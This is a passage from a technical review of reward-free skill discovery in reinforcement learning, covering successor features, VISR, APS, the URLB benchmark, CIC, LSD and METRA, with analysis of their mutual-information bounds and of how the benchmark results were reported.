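The third stage can also fail. Straight-line distance does not account for walls, so an agent may get stuck next to a wall with its goal on the other side. Campos and colleagues needed another technique to get the agent out of such dead ends in the maze with narrow passages.

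Separating the stages has practical benefits. In a corridor, moving the starting point from the centre to one side completely changed the skills that the other methods learned but had little effect on EDL's. Changing the states used in the second stage also restricted EDL's skills to one side of a maze. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023) extends this idea by using human preferences to guide exploration towards regions where people want skills.

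### Successor features

APS takes a different approach to H(S|Z), based on successor features. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) introduced these in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* to let an agent reuse what it has learned when the reward changes but the environment does not. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

r(s,a,s′) = φ(s,a,s′)·w.

The feature vector φ describes what happens in a transition, and the task vector w describes how much each feature is worth. The expected sum of future rewards for taking action a in state s and then following policy π, known as the action value Q, then also splits into two parts:

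Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)·w, with ψ(s,a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …].

The vector ψ contains the successor features, each of which is the expected discounted sum of one feature under π. They do not depend on w. An agent can learn them with ordinary reinforcement learning methods by treating each feature as a reward.

Suppose the two features are food and water. Under some policy, going left leads to an expected 3 units of food and 1 of water, and going right leads to 1 of food and 2 of water. If only food is valuable, w = (1, 0), and the values are 3 for left and 1 for right. If only water is valuable, w = (0, 1), and the values are 1 for left and 2 for right. When the reward changes from food to water, the agent can switch from left to right without any new experience.

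An agent with several policies can compute these values for each one and take the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting behaviour is at least as good as the best of the original policies if the values are exact. If each value is off by at most ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99 this is 200ε, so the guarantee is weak unless the values are very accurate. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) later showed that some guarantees also hold when the features cannot express the new reward exactly.

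The method does not specify how to obtain the features, and a reward-free agent cannot choose them to suit a task it has not yet seen.

### VISR: the discriminator supplies the features

Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019) found an answer in DIAYN's discriminator. Their method, VISR, which they present in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, uses the skill-entropy form, but each skill is also a task vector w. For this to work, the discriminator's reward for a skill has to equal the successor-feature reward for a task:

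log q(w|s) = φ(s)·w.

VISR achieves this by scaling both vectors to length 1 and using the von Mises-Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian for directions. Its density is

q(w|s) = C exp(κ φ(s)·w),

where κ sets how concentrated the distribution is and C makes the total probability 1. With κ = 1, the logarithm is the inner product plus a constant. The reward is highest, at 1, when φ(s) points in the same direction as w.

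Fixing κ at 1 keeps the discriminator's distribution over skill vectors broad. With five-dimensional vectors, as in the Atari experiments, the normalising constant subtracts 0.10 nats, so the bound cannot exceed 0.90 nats. This is equivalent to about 2.5 perfectly distinguishable skills, although VISR can draw infinitely many. The skills may be more distinct than the bound indicates, because a larger κ would raise the bound without changing how φ(s)·w ranks states.

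When a task reward arrives, the agent runs some episodes with random skills and records the features and rewards. Linear regression then finds the w for which φ(s)·w best predicts the reward. Because w is also a skill, the agent already has a policy for it.

Hansen and colleagues pretrained VISR for 250 million steps on each of 57 Atari games, then gave it 100,000 steps with access to the score. VISR reached a mean human-normalised score of 109.16 and a median of 8.99. Choosing the best of the random skills from the same episodes gave a mean of 63.57 and a median of 3.45. Regression therefore worked much better than trial and error on the same data, even though a game's score may not be linear in the five learned features.

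VISR's exploration was weaker. Before it received any scores, its mean was 49.66, compared with 41.19 for an agent given a constant reward for staying alive. A mean above 100 with a median below 10 shows that VISR did very well on a few games and poorly on most.

*Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* describes another way to choose a skill, by finding the one whose discriminator reward is most similar to the task reward. The search takes no steps in the environment but requires a formula for the task reward. In a test with DADS skills, this method scored 83.4 before fine-tuning, compared with 74.6 for trying ten random skills and keeping the best.

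### APS: VISR with APT's entropy reward

APS (Active Pretraining with Successor Features) combines VISR with APT. Liu and Abbeel wanted VISR's quick adaptation and APT's exploration, and they derived the combination from the state-entropy form of mutual information.

For H(S), they use APT's particle reward. For the other term, replacing p(s|z) with a model gives a lower bound:

−H(S|Z) ≥ E[log q(s|z)].

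The model again comes from the von Mises-Fisher distribution. The expression exp(φ(s)·w) treats its two vectors alike, so it can serve as a density over w for a given φ or as a density over φ for a given w. Liu and Abbeel therefore set log q(s|w) = φ(s)·w, leaving out the constant. The full reward is

r = φ(s)·w + log( 1 + (1/k) Σ ‖h − h⁽ʲ⁾‖⁵ ), with h = φ(s′),

where the h⁽ʲ⁾ are the k nearest neighbours of h in the minibatch. The power is 5 because the features have five dimensions.

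Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a random task vector w of length 1, and replace it every 10 steps.
2. Usually take the action with the highest value ψ(s,a,w)·w, and sometimes a random one.
3. Store the transition, sample a minibatch and compute the reward.
4. Update ψ so that ψ·w predicts the sum of future rewards.
5. Update φ to increase φ(s)·w, which makes the features point towards the skill that was running.

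The inner product lies between −1 and 1. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the particle term lies between 0 and log 33 = 3.50. Both terms depend on the same features, so training φ to recognise skills also changes the distances the agent uses to measure novelty.

Once the score is available, the agent runs random skills for ten episodes or 40,000 steps, whichever comes first. It then finds w by regression, as in VISR, and fine-tunes for 60,000 steps.

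### Two readings of the inner product

Liu and Abbeel read φ(s)·w as the logarithm of a density over states. This is not quite right, because the von Mises-Fisher distribution adds up to 1 over directions, not over states, and many states can share the same feature vector. It is a proper density over the features, which we can call Φ. With the normalising constant included,

H(Φ) + E[log q(φ|w)] ≤ I(Φ;W) ≤ I(S;W).

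The second inequality holds because features computed from a state cannot contain more information about the skill than the state does. Read this way, the APS objective is a lower bound on mutual information in feature space if H(Φ) is exact. But APS only estimates H(Φ), from a minibatch of 32. Vectors of length 1 in five dimensions also lie on a four-dimensional surface, so the correct power would be 4. The value the algorithm computes is therefore not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

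The inner product is also VISR's discriminator, and APS trains it in the same way. On this reading, its average plus a constant is already a lower bound on I(S;Z), with the entropy H(Z) included. Adding state entropy then gives, for an accurate discriminator,

I(S;Z) + H(S) = 2H(S) − H(S|Z),

which counts state entropy twice.

Both readings can hold because a bound need not be tight. The task vectors are spread evenly over the sphere, so H(W) is the largest entropy any distribution on the sphere can have, and H(Φ) cannot exceed it. Replacing H(W) with H(Φ) therefore loosens VISR's bound. Since H(W) is constant, maximising this looser bound is the same as maximising VISR's bound plus a bonus for spreading out the features.

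The bonus changes which behaviour is best. The table gives values in nats for the earlier four-state example with two skills, assuming a perfect discriminator and exact entropies. It includes the case from the SMM comparison in which both skills cover all four states.

| | Case A | Case B | Both skills cover everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(S;Z) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| H(S) | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
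| I(S;Z) + H(S) | 1.39 | 2.08 | 1.39 |

Each quantity alone leaves case B tied with another case. Only their sum ranks it first, as the case where the skills are distinct and cover the whole space. So if APS does count state entropy twice, it departs from its stated objective but may explore better as a result. The sum is also proportional to the objective of SMM's skill version with a weight of one half on H(S|Z).

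### What APS achieved

Liu and Abbeel first used two gridworlds to show why they combined VISR and APT. In the easy one, the agent had to collect a key that opened a passage to the goal. The harder one had two keys and two passages. After pretraining, VISR succeeded more often than APT in the easy gridworld, but APT did much better in the hard one. This fits their explanation that VISR adapts quickly but explores too little.

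The main test used the same 26 Atari games and step counts as the APT experiments. The table gives human-normalised scores, including those of VISR and APT agents that Liu and Abbeel retrained for a controlled comparison.

| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| APS | 58.80 | 99.04 |
| APS, separate encoder for the particle term | 51.45 | 87.59 |
| APS without fine-tuning | 49.18 | 81.41 |
| APT, earlier result | 47.50 | 69.55 |
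| VISR, retrained, with fine-tuning | 31.87 | 68.95 |
| APT, retrained, without fine-tuning | 19.85 | 58.23 |
| VISR, earlier result | 12.36 | 64.31 |

APS had the highest scores of any method in the paper, and on the full set of 57 games it beat the human score on 15, compared with 12 for the best earlier method. The objective explains only part of the lead over VISR, because VISR's median rose from 12.36 to 31.87 when it was retrained for the controlled comparison. The comparison with the retrained APT is less fair, because APT cannot adapt to a game's score without fine-tuning. APS's median is about 11 points higher than the earlier result for fine-tuned APT. The APS result is an average of five runs, while the variants were run only three times.

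Another experiment tested whether APS benefited from collecting better data or from making better use of it. One method collected experience and trained on it, while a second method learned from the same experience. APT agents trained on APS's data did better than APS agents trained on APT's data, especially in games that require exploration, and the same was true with VISR in place of APT. These results suggest that much of APS's advantage came from the states it visited.

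## 2021 to 2026: the common benchmark, and CIC

By 2021, research groups had tested their reward-free methods on different tasks, with different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so their scores were not comparable. Laskin and colleagues addressed this with the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), which tests every method with the same robots, tasks, learning algorithm and amount of training. Methods that learn skills scored lowest, and the following year several of the same researchers designed CIC, a skill-learning method, to score higher.

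### Three robots and twelve tasks

URLB uses three simulated robots from the DeepMind Control suite, with four tasks for each. The walker, a two-legged robot that moves only in a vertical plane, has to stand, walk, run and flip. The quadruped has to stand, walk, run and jump. The Jaco arm, which has a three-fingered gripper, has to reach a target at the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right. Episodes have a fixed length, so a fall does not end them.

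Pretraining lasts up to two million steps. Fine-tuning then lasts 100,000 steps, starting from the pretrained networks and an empty replay buffer. To make tasks comparable, the benchmark divides each agent's score by that of an "expert", an agent trained on the task reward alone for two million steps. Laskin and colleagues would consider the benchmark solved when agents bring this ratio close to 1.

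Agents that directly observe the robot's state all learn with DDPG, an algorithm that trains a policy alongside a value function. Agents that see images use DrQ-v2, which builds on DDPG.

The benchmark includes eight methods. APT and Proto-RL maximise state entropy, while DIAYN, SMM and APS learn skills. ICM, random network distillation (RND) and Disagreement give rewards for prediction error or uncertainty. Disagreement trains five models of the environment and rewards the variance of their predictions. The benchmark runs each method with ten random seeds per task.

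### Different rankings from states and from pixels

The best methods reached 40% to 70% of the expert's score. An agent with no pretraining was competitive with most of them when learning from states. The skill methods did worse as a group than the entropy and prediction-error methods.

The URLB paper names APT and Proto-RL as the leading methods when learning from states, but its table does not clearly support this. On the quadruped, RND and Disagreement both average 0.75 after two million steps, while APT averages 0.52. They also do at least as well as APT on the Jaco arm.

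Most methods lost 20% to 50% of their performance when learning from pixels. The paper names ICM as the leader in this setting, although Disagreement scored highest on all four walker tasks and RND on all four quadruped tasks. APT did worse than no pretraining on all eight tasks. On the walker's walking task, APT scored 35 before normalisation, compared with 141 without pretraining and 424 for Disagreement.

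In its original paper, APT learned faster from images than an agent trained from scratch. URLB replaced APT's contrastive encoder and shortened its pretraining, so the poor result may be due more to these changes than to maximising entropy. Pretraining with Proto-RL, which was designed for images, improved results on the walker but not on the quadruped.

### More pretraining, sometimes worse results

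Laskin and colleagues expected longer pretraining to help. They grouped the results by type of method, robot and kind of observation, and in 9 of the 18 groups performance did not improve or got worse with longer pretraining. The table shows how much the effect depended on the robot, using the average normalised score over each robot's four tasks for agents learning from states.

| | Quadruped, 100,000 steps | Quadruped, 2 million | Jaco arm, 100,000 steps | Jaco arm, 2 million |
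|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Disagreement | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| APT | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| APS | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

Without pretraining, the averages are 0.28 for the quadruped and 0.49 for the arm. Longer pretraining helped RND, Disagreement and APT on the quadruped, but all four methods got worse on the arm. One possible reason is that only the networks carry over into fine-tuning. A policy trained for two million steps to seek unusual arm positions may have more to unlearn before it can hold the arm still at a target.

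APS changed most, with its average over all 12 tasks falling from 0.74 after 100,000 steps of pretraining to 0.56 after two million. The low ranking of skill methods therefore depends partly on how much pretraining they had when researchers measured them.

### CIC: matching transitions to skills

Laskin and colleagues suspected that the skill methods had too few skills. In URLB, DIAYN had 16 separate skills, SMM had a 4-dimensional skill vector, and APS had a 10-dimensional one. With so few skills, and no penalty for falling, the easiest skills for a discriminator to recognise may be different ways of lying on the ground.

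CIC, short for Contrastive Intrinsic Control, uses skill vectors of 64 numbers, each drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The agent draws a new vector every 50 steps. A training step goes as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 transitions from the replay buffer, together with the skills that were running.
2. Use one encoder to embed each transition τ = (s, s′) and another to embed each skill z.
3. Compute the similarity f(τ,z) of every transition to every skill, as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings divided by a temperature T.
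4. Update both encoders so that each skill is more similar to its own transition than to the other 1,023.
5. Compute the intrinsic reward and update the policy with DDPG.

Step 4 raises a contrastive bound, a lower bound on mutual information that comes from telling matched pairs from mismatched ones:

I(τ;Z) ≥ E[ f(τ,z) − log( (1/N) Σ exp f(τⱼ,z) ) ].

The sum runs over all N transitions in the minibatch, including the matching one. Suppose the minibatch has four transitions, and a skill has similarity 2 to its own transition and 0 to the other three. Its score is 2 − log((e² + 3)/4) = 1.05 nats. If all four similarities were equal, the score would be 0.

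### A ceiling of 6.93 nats, or lower

The sum includes the matching transition, so the average inside the logarithm is at least exp f(τ,z)/N. The score therefore cannot exceed log N, which is 6.93 nats for 1,024 samples. This is much higher than DIAYN's limit of 2.77 nats with 16 skills, but the bound still cannot distinguish an agent with 1,024 perfectly recognisable skills from one with a million.

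The temperature T can lower the ceiling further. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the bound is at most the average similarity of matched pairs minus the average similarity of all pairs. For embeddings of length 1, that difference cannot exceed 1/T. *Balancing State Exploration and Skill Diversity in Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same similarity function with T = 0.5, which limits the bound to 2 nats, equivalent to about seven perfectly distinguishable skills.

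Laskin and colleagues do not consider the log N ceiling a serious problem. They point out that contrastive methods learn good image features even when the bound is loose, probably because of the networks' structure. However, a loose bound is a poor measure of how many skills the agent has learned.

### Counting entropy twice, then using only entropy

CIC starts from the state-entropy form of mutual information, H(τ) − H(τ|Z). Laskin and colleagues estimate H(τ) with a particle estimator and use the contrastive score, which they call log q(τ|z), for the second term. But the average score is already a lower bound on the whole mutual information, by their own inequality, so adding H(τ) counts entropy twice, as in APS.

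For a given skill, the exponentiated scores average exactly 1 over the minibatch, so they estimate the ratio p(τ|z)/p(τ) rather than a density. The average logarithm of this ratio is the mutual information.

The NeurIPS version, *Contrastive Intrinsic Control for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues), leaves out the explicit inequality. It keeps the same score formula and still adds the entropy term, so the double counting remains.

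In experiments on the walker and quadruped tasks, however, Laskin and colleagues found that particle entropy alone was a better reward than any of the three that added a second term. The conference version repeated the comparison with more seeds.

| Added to the entropy reward | Preprint, 3 seeds | Conference version, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive score | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Similarity of transition and skill | 0.71 | 0.70 |
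| Uncertainty of the discriminator | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Adding the contrastive term made little difference on the walker but lowered the quadruped's score from 0.76 to 0.45 in the conference version. Laskin and colleagues suspect the two terms need careful weighting.

The final reward is therefore the average log distance from a transition's embedding to its nearest neighbours in the minibatch, much as in APT. The policy still receives the skill as an input, but it is not directly rewarded for behaviour that identifies the skill. Skills affect the reward only through the embedding, because the encoder learns to separate transitions from different skills. This probably explains why CIC had the highest state entropy but relatively low mutual information in the CeSD paper's maze comparison.

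The embedding does matter, since the agent's behaviour on the quadruped's standing task collapsed when the researchers removed the contrastive learning. It also collapsed when they kept the contrastive learning but used its score as the only reward. They ran three seeds and measured the task reward without fine-tuning. Skill vectors of 64 numbers worked best, and those with fewer than about 10 did no better than earlier skill methods.

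### The gains over APS and Proto-RL

For the main comparison, Laskin and colleagues used the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. CIC scored 0.77, which was 18% higher than Proto-RL (0.65) and 79% higher than APS (0.43). Both versions of the paper give these figures, but only the preprint includes them in its abstract. APT also scored 0.65, so CIC's gain over it was also 18%.

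The next table gives ordinary averages for each robot, based on the task scores in the preprint.

| | Walker | Quadruped | Jaco arm | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| DIAYN | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| APS | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Proto-RL | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| APT | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| CIC | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

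CIC does well on all three robots. APT does better than CIC on the quadruped but much worse on the arm. Because the two methods have similar rewards, CIC's advantage probably comes from its encoder and from having skills as an input. DIAYN and APS do worse overall than no pretraining.

The 79% gain over APS is less certain. When the researchers reran all the earlier methods with the URLB code, APS averaged 0.46, compared with 0.56 in the URLB paper. With that higher score, CIC's lead over APS on the ordinary average would shrink from 65% to about 35%.

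The scores of other methods changed even more between the two papers. On the quadruped's walking task, Disagreement fell from 721 to 293 before normalisation, while APT rose from 434 to 770. Both papers report the same pretraining length, fine-tuning budget and number of seeds, and the changes are several times larger than the reported errors. A lead of 18% is smaller than many of these unexplained changes.

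### ComSD: a different weight for each skill

Liu and colleagues' method, ComSD, adds a reward for recognisable skills to CIC's entropy reward. They found that no fixed weight on the skill reward worked well. A low weight produced energetic but similar movements, and a high weight produced distinct but static poses.

ComSD therefore makes the weight depend on the skill. In the walker and quadruped experiments, the weight is proportional to the first number in the skill vector, so a skill whose first number is 0 is trained only to explore. Another factor scales the weight for each robot, from 0.001 for the quadruped to 1.25 for the hopper, so the method still needs considerable tuning.

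Liu and colleagues tested ComSD on 16 tasks with the walker, quadruped, hopper and cheetah. After fine-tuning, it performed about as well as CIC on the walker and better on the quadruped. But they always fine-tuned a skill whose first number was 0. That skill never received the reward for recognisable skills, so the result provides little evidence about that reward.

In their second, more informative test, they froze the skills and trained a controller for two million steps to choose among them. ComSD did best on 15 of the 16 tasks. CIC often started higher but did not improve, probably because its skills were too similar to be worth combining. On the walker, ComSD's skills ranged from nearly static to very active, while CIC's were all very active and APS's were all nearly static.

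CIC also worked poorly with image inputs. On the cheetah running task, a CIC agent scored 7 after fine-tuning, compared with 226 for the same learning algorithm without pretraining. ComSD, which used an extra contrastive objective that compared successive images, scored 315.

### DiMS: skills in clusters

In *Discovering Mixture Skills for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ma, Xuan and colleagues combine discrete and continuous skills. Each skill in their method, DiMS, has three parts: a label that selects a cluster of behaviours, a vector that selects a behaviour within the cluster, and a second vector that determines where the clusters lie. An autoencoder learns this structure from the states in the replay buffer. DiMS resembles EDL, but it explores, discovers skills and trains the policy at the same time.

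The DiMS reward has two terms. The first is meant to reward states from which the encoder can infer the skill, although the printed formula, −log q(z|s), has the wrong sign for this. The second is an RND bonus whose weight falls during training, so DiMS explores by prediction error instead of particle entropy. Replacing RND with APT's reward lowered scores mainly on the Jaco arm.

Ma and colleagues compared 11 methods on all 12 URLB tasks, with ten seeds each. DiMS had the highest overall score. It beat CIC on the arm (p = 0.03) but did slightly worse on the walker. A version of DiMS trained in separate stages scored lower, especially on the arm, and replacing the clusters with discrete codes lowered the scores further.

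For this comparison, a different group also reran CIC and the older methods, though it had its own method to promote. DIAYN scored noticeably higher than in the URLB paper because the researchers changed how they chose a skill for fine-tuning. They returned the robot to its starting position before trying each skill, instead of switching skills in the middle of an episode.

### Skills that people recognise

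None of these objectives distinguishes useful behaviour from behaviour that is merely varied. Laskin and colleagues warn that CIC's chaotic movements would probably break a real robot. In some later methods, people therefore indicate which behaviours they want.

Earlier methods of this kind asked people to choose between pairs of behaviours. Hussonnois and colleagues argue that this becomes inefficient when people want many kinds of behaviour, because each comparison is less likely to be informative about any one kind. In their method, SRSD, a person instead labels a short clip with the behaviour it shows, such as running or jumping, or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels, and each skill earns an extra reward for behaviour that fits its assigned category. The rest of the reward resembles ComSD's.

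With 1,400 labels, SRSD was more likely than not to beat each of the other methods on a randomly chosen task after fine-tuning. But in the robot experiments, a program generated the labels from the rewards of the test tasks, so SRSD received information about those tasks during pretraining that CIC and ComSD did not. SRSD also used a different learning algorithm, so its scores are not comparable with URLB's. The researchers tested human labels only in a simple navigation task, where they gave 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes.

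### Where the scores stand

Some URLB tasks are now close to solved from state observations. The table gives the best normalised score for each walker and quadruped task in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, which includes CIC, ComSD and CeSD.

| | Stand | Walk | Flip or jump | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Quadruped | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Running remains well below the expert's level. CeSD has the highest score on every quadruped task, while CIC and ComSD lead on the walker. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, DiMS scores higher than CIC, CeSD and BeCL, the three methods from this literature's top group that the comparison includes. METRA, which rewards distance travelled instead of mutual information, had low scores on the quadruped in a reimplementation without its original settings.

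### What a fine-tuning score measures

A high URLB score can come from broad exploration, a good encoder, a convenient starting policy or a lucky choice of skill, and the benchmark cannot separate these causes. Comparing results from state and pixel inputs helps to isolate the encoder's effect. But fine-tuning starts with an empty replay buffer, so the score does not directly reward an agent for the states it found during pretraining. An agent may have explored the whole environment and still score badly because its final policy is hard to retrain.

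How to choose the skill is especially unclear for CIC. According to the preprint, the agent tries 11 skill vectors, with all 64 numbers set to 0 in the first, 0.1 in the second, and so on up to 1. During pretraining, the 64 numbers are random and their average is between 0.4 and 0.6 more than 99% of the time, so most of these candidates are unlike any skill the agent has practised. In the pseudocode, the agent also acts at random during the search, in which case the rewards would not depend on the skill. Liu and colleagues report that CIC's official code sets every number to 0.5. They also point out that fine-tuning uses only one skill, so it cannot show whether the others are any different.

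The tasks are also few and similar. The four arm tasks differ only in the position of the target, and most of the walker and quadruped tasks require the robot to stay upright and move. URLB's procedure fine-tunes each pretrained agent separately on all four of its robot's tasks. The 120 fine-tuning runs behind each method's score may therefore come from only 30 pretrained agents, which would make the results less certain than if the runs were independent.

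The researchers also used task scores to choose each method's settings. A user who did not know the future task could not do this, so the published scores probably overstate how well the methods would work on a new robot.

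## 2022 to 2026: whether mutual information is the right quantity

The CIC experiments got their best results with no mutual-information reward. Two papers with Seohong Park as first author offer the explanation that mutual information ignores distance. Their methods, LSD and METRA, instead reward the agent for travelling far in a direction that the skill selects. A Princeton group replied in 2024 that METRA works largely because it still learns from mutual information. But the group's own method fails when the policy maximises mutual information alone.

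### A centimetre or a room

Suppose a robot on a straight track has two equally likely skills, which take it to different end points. If the robot's sensors can distinguish the end points, the mutual information between skill and end point is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, whether they are a centimetre or ten metres apart. Stretching the track only rescales the positions, as a change of units would, and rescaling does not affect mutual information.

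Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, point out that the objective therefore has infinitely many optima, and argue that training will settle on one that is easy to reach. A four-legged robot can hold different poses more easily than it can walk in different directions, and a discriminator can identify the skill from the joint angles. In their experiments, the ant trained with DIAYN adopted various postures but stayed in place.

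Adding skills raises DIAYN's log K ceiling but doesn't remove this problem, because a robot can hold many distinct poses without moving. Giving the discriminator only the robot's horizontal position, as in some of the DIAYN and DADS experiments, leads to walking, but it doesn't reward the agent for learning skills that differ in other ways.

### LSD: a reward for displacement

LSD, short for Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery, starts from VIC's objective, in which a discriminator guesses the skill from the first and last states of an episode, s₀ and s_T. Let the skill be a continuous vector z, and let a network φ turn each state into a vector of the same size. If the discriminator's guess is a Gaussian centred on φ(s_T) − φ(s₀), the variational lower bound is, up to a constant,

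E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z] − ½ E‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖².

The first term rewards a displacement in the direction of z, and the second penalises its length. Together they are highest when the displacement equals z. The network can map a centimetre of real movement to a displacement of that length, so the robot gains nothing by moving further.

LSD drops the second term and prevents the stretching with a constraint:

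‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

The features can now change by no more than the state does, so the agent has to travel further to raise the objective. On the track, let z be −1 for one skill and +1 for the other, and let φ be the robot's position in metres. Skills that end half a centimetre to either side of the start score 0.005, and skills that end five metres to either side score 5.

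The displacement over an episode is the sum of the displacements at each step, which gives a reward that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use:

**r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.**

If the robot moves a leg and returns to its earlier pose, the positive and negative rewards cancel, apart from discounting. The robot gets no further reward for holding a distinctive pose after reaching it, whereas DIAYN would reward the pose at every step.

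The agent can later use the same features to reach a goal g from state s without further training, by choosing the skill that points from φ(s) to φ(g). It can recompute the direction as it moves, or change to another goal.

LSD has no more settings to tune than DIAYN. Park and colleagues report that LSD had the widest coverage in five simulated robot environments and the best results on seven later tasks. But its constraint depends on the straight-line distance between states, so the choice of units matters again. Straight-line distance also works poorly for camera images.

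### METRA: counting steps instead of metres

*METRA* (Metric-Aware Abstraction; Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) kept LSD's reward but defined the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. This distance depends on how the environment works, not on whether the agent observes joint angles or camera images.

It is enough to limit the features over a single step:

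‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for every pair of successive states.

If this holds, the features of two states that are n steps apart can differ by at most n. Since φ often has only a few dimensions, it cannot represent every detail of the state. The reward is highest when φ represents the details that take many steps to change. A robot can change its pose quickly but needs much longer to cross a field, so using two dimensions for its position yields more reward than using them for the angle of a knee.

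Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a linear version of METRA with a squared objective is equivalent to PCA with distance measured in steps instead of in a straight line.

They derive the reward from a quantity called the Wasserstein dependency measure:

I_W(S;Z) = W( p(s,z), p(s)p(z) ).

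Mutual information compares the same two distributions, but with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the track example, if probability can move between positions but not between skills, half of it must cross the gap, so the measure is half a centimetre in the first case and five metres in the second.

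A standard theorem rewrites the measure as a search for a score function f:

I_W(S;Z) = max over f of E[f(s,z)] − E[f(s,z̃)].

Here z is the skill that was running in state s, and z̃ is an unrelated skill. The score may not change faster than the distance between its inputs. Three simplifications lead from here to METRA's reward:

1. Write f(s,z) as φ(s)·ψ(z), and limit how fast φ and ψ can change separately.
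2. Consider only the last state of the episode, then split φ(s_T) into a sum of changes at each step.
3. Set ψ(z) = z and draw skills with an average of zero, which makes the second expectation disappear.

The separate limits in the first step are not equivalent to the original limit on f. The third step restricts METRA to behaviours that move in a straight line through feature space, although the robot's path in the environment can be curved. The reward therefore approximates the Wasserstein measure. Applying the same steps with straight-line distances gives LSD.

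Counting steps also has a limitation, because the feature distance must be the same in both directions, while the number of steps may not be. If a robot can fall from a ledge in ten steps but needs a hundred to climb back, the feature distance cannot exceed ten. Park and colleagues suggest using a distance that can depend on direction instead.

### Walking learned from camera images

Park and colleagues tested METRA in five simulated environments. The ant and half-cheetah agents observed the robot's state directly. The other agents saw only 64 × 64-pixel colour images, and controlled a quadruped, a humanoid or a robot arm in a kitchen with six possible tasks. Episodes did not end early when a robot fell, so METRA lacked the signal about balance that helped DIAYN's hopper. For the quadruped and humanoid, however, the researchers coloured the floor so that the images showed the robot's location.

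They compared METRA with 11 earlier methods, usually with eight random seeds.

| Environment | Observation | METRA's skills |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | State, 29 dimensions | 2-dimensional vector |
| Half-cheetah | State | 16 separate skills |
| Quadruped | Images | 4-dimensional vector |
| Humanoid | Images | 2-dimensional vector |
| Kitchen | Images | 24 separate skills |

Among the skill-learning methods, METRA had the widest coverage in most environments and was the only one to learn to travel in various directions with the image-based quadruped and humanoid. LSD learned to travel with the ant and half-cheetah but failed when its observations were images. This fits the argument that pixels need a different measure of distance.

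The researchers also compared METRA with six exploration methods, including APT and APS. They counted every grid cell an agent visited at any time during training, a measure that favours methods that keep moving to new places. METRA still had the highest coverage in most environments. The exploration methods did reasonably well in the kitchen but did not fully explore the area around the ant. Park and colleagues attribute this incomplete coverage to the nearly endless combinations of positions, joint angles and velocities, which an agent can keep exploring without travelling far.

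For the four moving robots, coverage counted only horizontal position. An agent that spread its visits evenly over joint angles would get no credit, even if its state entropy was high. The results therefore show that METRA is good at learning to travel, but not that it explores the full state space better than APT.

The tests on later tasks are more useful evidence. In one, a controller learned to choose among frozen skills on five tasks. METRA's skills were the best or nearly the best on each, with four seeds. METRA also did best on five goal-reaching tasks, including against LEXA, which trains a separate policy to reach goals. Many of these tasks again require the robot to travel, which suits METRA. None of the tests repeats URLB's fine-tuning test, where METRA's quadruped scores were low in the reimplementation described earlier.

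METRA makes relatively few training updates for the experience it collects, with only one for every 16 environment steps on the quadruped and humanoid. The researchers therefore emphasise its speed in hours of computation and acknowledge that it could use its experience more efficiently.

### Is METRA really a mutual-information method?

*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) argues that METRA's success does not require a Wasserstein distance. MISL stands for mutual information skill learning. Benjamin Eysenbach, the first author of DIAYN, is a co-author. The paper treats learning the features φ and learning the policy as separate parts of METRA's training. Its argument has three propositions, in which δ = φ(s′) − φ(s) is the change in the features over one step and each skill z is a random vector of length 1.

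The first proposition concerns the constraint. METRA is supposed to keep the length of δ at or below 1 for every pair of successive states. To do this exactly, the algorithm would need a separate penalty weight for every pair, but it uses a single weight for all of them. It therefore limits only the average:

E‖δ‖² ≤ 1.

According to the proposition, the best features make this average exactly 1. If it were lower, scaling up all the features would increase the objective without breaking the constraint.

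Zheng and colleagues trained METRA on the ant for 20 million steps and measured ‖δ‖² for 10,000 transitions from the replay buffer. The average was 0.9884, close to the predicted value. The individual values were spread out and some were above 1, so some transitions violated the original constraint, which the average alone could not show. METRA's features therefore do not strictly satisfy the condition that connects them to numbers of steps.

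The second proposition connects the feature loss to a contrastive bound on mutual information, like the one in CIC:

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[δ·z] − E[ log E exp(δ·z̃) ],

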